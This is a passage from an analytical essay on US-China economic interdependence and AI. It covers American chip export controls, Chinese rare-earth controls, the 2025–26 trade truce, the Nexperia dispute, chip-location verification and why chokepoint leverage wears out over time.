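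Doubling trade between two countries cut the probability of armed conflict between them by roughly 30 per cent, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a research summary co-written by one of the researchers. The effect was largest in East and South-East Asia, and China was among the countries where trade reduced the risk most. If the relationship holds equally in reverse, halving trade would raise the risk by about 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

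This is good evidence that trade helps prevent conflict on average, but Taiwan's case is unusual because China denies its right to exist as a separate state. The data also end before the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips, so they cover a period when most governments expected trade to keep growing.

The usual counterexample is the First World War. Shortly before it, the British writer Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly to be worthwhile. He was right about the cost, but Britain and Germany, which traded heavily with each other, still went to war in 1914. Leaders can ignore such warnings if they expect to win quickly, and a Chinese government that believed it could take Taiwan in 14 hours might give little thought to a long chip shortage.

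In Pham and Scholten's summary, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that expectations of future trade explain why dependence sometimes restrains leaders and sometimes provokes them. A country that needs foreign supplies has a strong reason for peace if it expects to keep getting them, but a reason to fight while it still can if it expects to lose them. Japan relied on American oil until the United States cut it off in 1941, and went to war within months.

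China's need for advanced chips could discourage a war or encourage one. Its leaders have seen Washington restrict sales, relax the restrictions and add surcharges, so they can't count on future supplies. This makes trade a weaker restraint than its present volume would suggest. Unlike Japan, China could not expect to solve its shortage by conquest, because the captured factories would need the same foreign suppliers. That dependence should make an invasion to obtain chips unattractive even if China expects its access to imports to worsen, but it gives less protection against an invasion meant to stop the United States from getting them.

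## American chip controls and Chinese rare-earth controls

The United States and China can also cut off each other's supplies in peacetime. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China has restricted exports of minerals that American factories need. In the autumn of 2025 each side announced measures that could have badly damaged the other's industries, and within weeks both suspended them. This is the closest case so far to two AI powers holding back because each could hurt the other, though the truce may have other explanations.

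### Who can use a chokepoint

Political scientists call this kind of pressure "weaponised interdependence". In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that networks of trade, finance and information grow unevenly, and that a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it or cut others off from it. Their argument challenged an older view that countries in a global economy depend on one another about equally, and that this makes coercion less effective.

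Besides having the hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States and its allies could exclude an enemy from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. The United States had no comparable way to exclude a country from the internet, although it could use its position there to gather information. China acquired much of its legal power over mineral exports only in 2020, when it passed an export control law.

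Cutting off a customer also costs the supplier sales. Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the year to January 2025, while China's exports of rare-earth magnets in 2024 were worth roughly $3 billion. China therefore gives up much less revenue when it stops selling magnets than the United States does when it stops selling AI chips. Customers later find other suppliers, which may cost the original supplier even more. Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 that states might overuse these tools and that their targets would respond.

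### From the first chip controls to the truce

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips or equipment for making advanced chips. A year later it closed several loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. China had begun requiring licences in August 2023 to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

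The dispute became much more serious in April 2025. Two days after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China that month, then allowed them again in July, after China agreed to release more rare earths.

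At the end of September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half-owned by them. This "affiliates rule" covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China placed export controls on five more rare earths. It also said that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. China would decide case by case whether to supply makers of advanced chips.

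China was copying the United States, which already restricts foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* had argued before October that the United States was having its own methods used against it. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that China had "pointed a bazooka" at the free world's supply chains, according to The Signal's *An age of coercion*. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

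Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025) and halved a 20 per cent tariff. China suspended its October controls and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026. It kept the April licensing system but agreed to make licences easier to get.

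The truce was due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended it by only two months. Bessent announced the extension in September and said they were exploring "a bigger deal" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). China confirmed on 9 November that its October 2025 controls would stay suspended until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Washington also continued to suspend the affiliates rule, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

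Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November without announcing a settlement. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation. A truce that suspends new controls can evidently leave a lot of pressure in place.

### What rare earths do in chip factories and data centres

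The rare earths are 17 metals, most of which are not especially rare. They are hard to separate because they are chemically similar, and China does most of the separating. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China mined about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets.

Neodymium makes very strong magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps them stay strong when hot. In a lithography machine, magnetic motors position the silicon wafer to within a few billionths of a metre. Other chip-making machines carve circuits with plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. Manufacturers coat the inside of these machines with compounds of yttrium, another rare earth, because plasma erodes these compounds only slowly.

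Data centres use magnets in hard disks and in many of the fans that cool their computers. Long fibre-optic cables need erbium to amplify their signals. Yttrium coatings protect the blades of gas turbines, such as those that power Colossus 2. The lasers that connect servers contain gallium, and optical fibre contains germanium.

A Chinese cut-off of rare earths would first delay new machines and spare parts. This equipment would keep running at first, because the magnets already in its motors would still work. Chip makers also need fairly small quantities of rare earths, so they can store several years' supply more easily than car makers can. China's leverage over American AI is therefore mostly indirect, through the wider economy, especially cars and weapons, and through the suppliers that AI companies share with everyone else.

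### Nexperia and the car makers

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, damaged countries outside the American-Chinese quarrel. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that control things like car windows and lights. Wingtech was already on an American blacklist, so the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself power over Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared the company's technology would move to China. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70 per cent of its products. The company's Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to that factory. Honda cut production in North America, and other car makers warned they might have to do the same.

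China began allowing exports for civilian use after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the two halves of the company kept fighting each other in court and over supplies. Honda could not settle the dispute, just as the UAE could not end the conflict that led to drone attacks on its data centres.

The damage to third parties probably increased the pressure for a settlement, since European and Japanese companies complained to everyone involved. But it also gave those companies reasons to avoid both sides. The Signal reports that when the EU Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed its members about the October controls, one in three said they wanted to move some of their sourcing elsewhere.

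### The suspicion that H20 chips could be tracked

Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker AI chip that it could sell to China under the American rules of 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped those sales by requiring a licence, but it reversed the decision in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had features that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely.

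The suspicion had some basis, because American politicians had proposed a law that would make exported AI chips report their location. A chip can do this by replying to a coded message from a computer at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The test can't turn a chip off, but a government that required it might later ask for a remote off switch.

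Nvidia denied that its chips contained "kill switches" or backdoors, and China published no evidence that they did. Chinese officials had another reason to discourage purchases, since this would help Huawei and other local chip designers. They may also have resented the American commerce secretary's remark that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology. The security warning could therefore have been sincere, a pretext or both.

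A remote switch would let the United States extend its controls to chips already installed in China. But the mere possibility of such a switch gave China a reason to refuse the chips, and if it refuses them, it won't depend on them. Similar suspicion could damage any arms-control scheme that relies on chips to report their location or activity, including the tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

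### What American companies may now sell to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, changed its rules for chip sales to China in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each American company's application to sell the H200 individually instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is considerably more powerful than the H20. Officials still presume refusal for chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that sellers must have each product tested independently in the United States, guard against remote use by others and show that American customers have enough chips.

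Few of the chips reached the ten Chinese companies that Washington had approved. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia made its first deliveries by August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October and announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

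An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips have roughly 40 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity by Epoch AI's latest estimate. They could provide nearly six times the computing power of Huawei's large site at Horinger. China was turning down a lot of computing power while its own companies were short of it.

Chinese companies have also used American chips outside China. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, which left some doubt about other requirements. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese firms may have obtained Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 American officials said that sales to such subsidiaries had required a licence since 2023 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

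A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them.

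The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Their deadline is 17 February 2027, about five weeks after the truce is due to expire. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also negotiates the truce, so he could offer to relax the rule in exchange for more rare earths.

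### How far each side has found substitutes

China's output of chips of all kinds rose 39 per cent, from 324 billion in 2022 to 451 billion in 2024. Most were simple chips, so the total is a poor guide to China's production of AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who then ran the American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other analysts gave much higher figures, partly because Huawei had stockpiled components made by TSMC. On Kessler's estimate, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong equalled three years of Huawei's production.

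Chinese manufacturers still lack EUV machines and have trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory. China has therefore replaced American suppliers much more successfully in ordinary chips than in those that matter most for training AI. Its refusal of the H200 shows that its leaders will accept a shortage now to give local producers customers, but not that those producers can already meet the demand.

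The United States has a similar problem with magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns the country's main rare-earth mine, and to guarantee it a minimum price. The company plans to be able to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from 2028. China exported about 58,000 tonnes in 2024 and used far more at home. In 2025 Lynas, an Australian company, began producing small quantities of separated dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia, the first commercial supply from outside China.

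Other governments want alternatives too. Fishman, of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a meeting early in 2026 at which Vice President Vance urged ministers from more than 50 countries to help break China's hold on rare earths. Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on China will be slow. China restricted rare-earth sales to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan then invested in Lynas and other suppliers. Japan's dependence fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent over more than a decade. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan again, over remarks about Taiwan, so it evidently thought it still had leverage.

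### Whether mutual leverage produced the truce

The timing supports the idea that China's rare-earth controls led the United States to suspend its affiliates rule. China announced its broadest controls ten days after the United States issued the rule, and the two governments suspended both measures together for the same period. Washington had usually refused to discuss export controls in trade talks because it treated them as a matter of national security. It had also dropped its restrictions on chip-design software in July, after China agreed to release more rare earths, and two such exchanges in four months are unlikely to be a coincidence.

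Trump's preferences could explain part of the result. He wanted a summit, calm financial markets and soybean sales to please farmers, and he had often treated controls as something to trade. The United States allowed H200 sales after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, so China's minerals may not have been the reason. A different president facing the same shortage of magnets might have kept the affiliates rule.

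The threat of higher tariffs may also have worried China more than chip controls did. China's economy relied heavily on exports, and the 100 per cent tariff would have hurt factories across the country. China blocked the H200 a year after the truce, which would be odd if it had agreed to the truce mainly to get better AI chips. The affiliates rule and the tariffs look more important, since they threatened thousands of companies that had nothing to do with AI.

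A less reassuring possibility is that both governments accepted the truce to gain time to become less dependent on each other, intending to resume the dispute once it would do them less harm. The short extension to January and the investment in substitutes fit this explanation well. It is compatible with the leverage explanation, since dependence would still have stopped them in 2025, but it makes the restraint look temporary.

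Mutual leverage therefore seems to have been necessary for this truce, at least on the American side, which retreated most clearly from its existing policy, but it was probably not sufficient. Confidential records of what each delegation feared would be better evidence than the sequence of public announcements.

### What the truce did not restrain

Even in trade, the restraint was narrow. China kept its April licensing system and released rare earths slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by AsiaOne, said the Chinese had learned not to fulfil their side of a promise all at once. The United States tightened its chip controls on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response. Beijing vowed to retaliate against such restrictions,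 but the truce was still in place two days after the summit.

The truce gives little information about cyberattacks. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman cite, argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch cyberattacks because the damage could come back to them. China has not disrupted American infrastructure using the access that Volt Typhoon gained, which fits Nye's argument but would also fit a plan to save that access for a war.

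The truce seems to have done more to limit the punishment of hacking than to limit hacking itself. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security for spying on American telephone companies, to avoid upsetting the trade agreement. Such leniency weakens deterrence by punishment.

The truce did not quieten the dispute over Taiwan. China held large military exercises around the island at the end of December 2025, two months after the Busan meeting. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that relations could suffer unless the United States kept "doing the right thing" on Taiwan. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks China has gained from changes in the American position on the island. If so, economic leverage may have restrained the United States, which would defend Taiwan, at least as much as China, which might invade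 it.

AI development also continued. The two governments discussed a channel for reporting serious AI incidents alongside their trade talks, but neither offered to limit its own AI projects in exchange for chips or minerals. The United States imposed the chip controls without saying what China could do to have them removed, so they were never the kind of threat MAIM requires. They are meant to deny China computing power whether or not it behaves cautiously.

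### Why leverage wears out

Using a chokepoint teaches customers that the supply is unreliable. Suppose that a manufacturer can buy its magnets from China for $1 million a year or from elsewhere for $1.5 million. If a Chinese cut-off would cost it $L$ million and it puts the yearly chance of one at $p$, it should pay the higher price when

$$pL > 0.5.$$

With $L$ at 20, the other supplier is worth the extra money if $p$ is above 2.5 per cent. Before 2025 a manager might have guessed that $p$ was 1 per cent and bought Chinese magnets. After one cut-off, the manager might guess 10 per cent and switch. China could respond by halving its price, but that would only raise the threshold to 5 per cent. Price cuts can still ruin a new competitor that has few loyal customers, which is why MP Materials wanted a guaranteed minimum price.

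Threatening a cut-off also raises $p$, though probably by less than carrying it out. The two-month extension has a similar effect, because buyers know the controls could return in January. Short extensions and slow deliveries give China leverage over Washington, but they also help its competitors find customers.

Leverage declines slowly when new suppliers need years to build mines or factories, and it can even grow for a while if demand rises faster than alternative supply. Trade through third countries weakens it sooner. After China banned exports of antimony, another industrial metal, to the United States in December 2024, American buyers obtained large amounts through Thailand and Mexico. Chinese firms similarly looked to Malaysia for chips. To close such routes, a government has to restrict more countries, as the United States did in November 2026, which gives more customers a reason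 to look for other suppliers.

The two dependencies are also unlikely to end at the same time. MP Materials aims to reach full magnet capacity in 2028, while China will not have a working EUV machine before 2030, according to the assessments cited by Pham and Scholten. If those dates hold, the United States may become less afraid of a Chinese cut-off while China still needs foreign chip-making machines. Washington would have less reason to hold back on chip controls, and Beijing would have a reason to restrict mineral exports while the restrictions would still hurt the United States.
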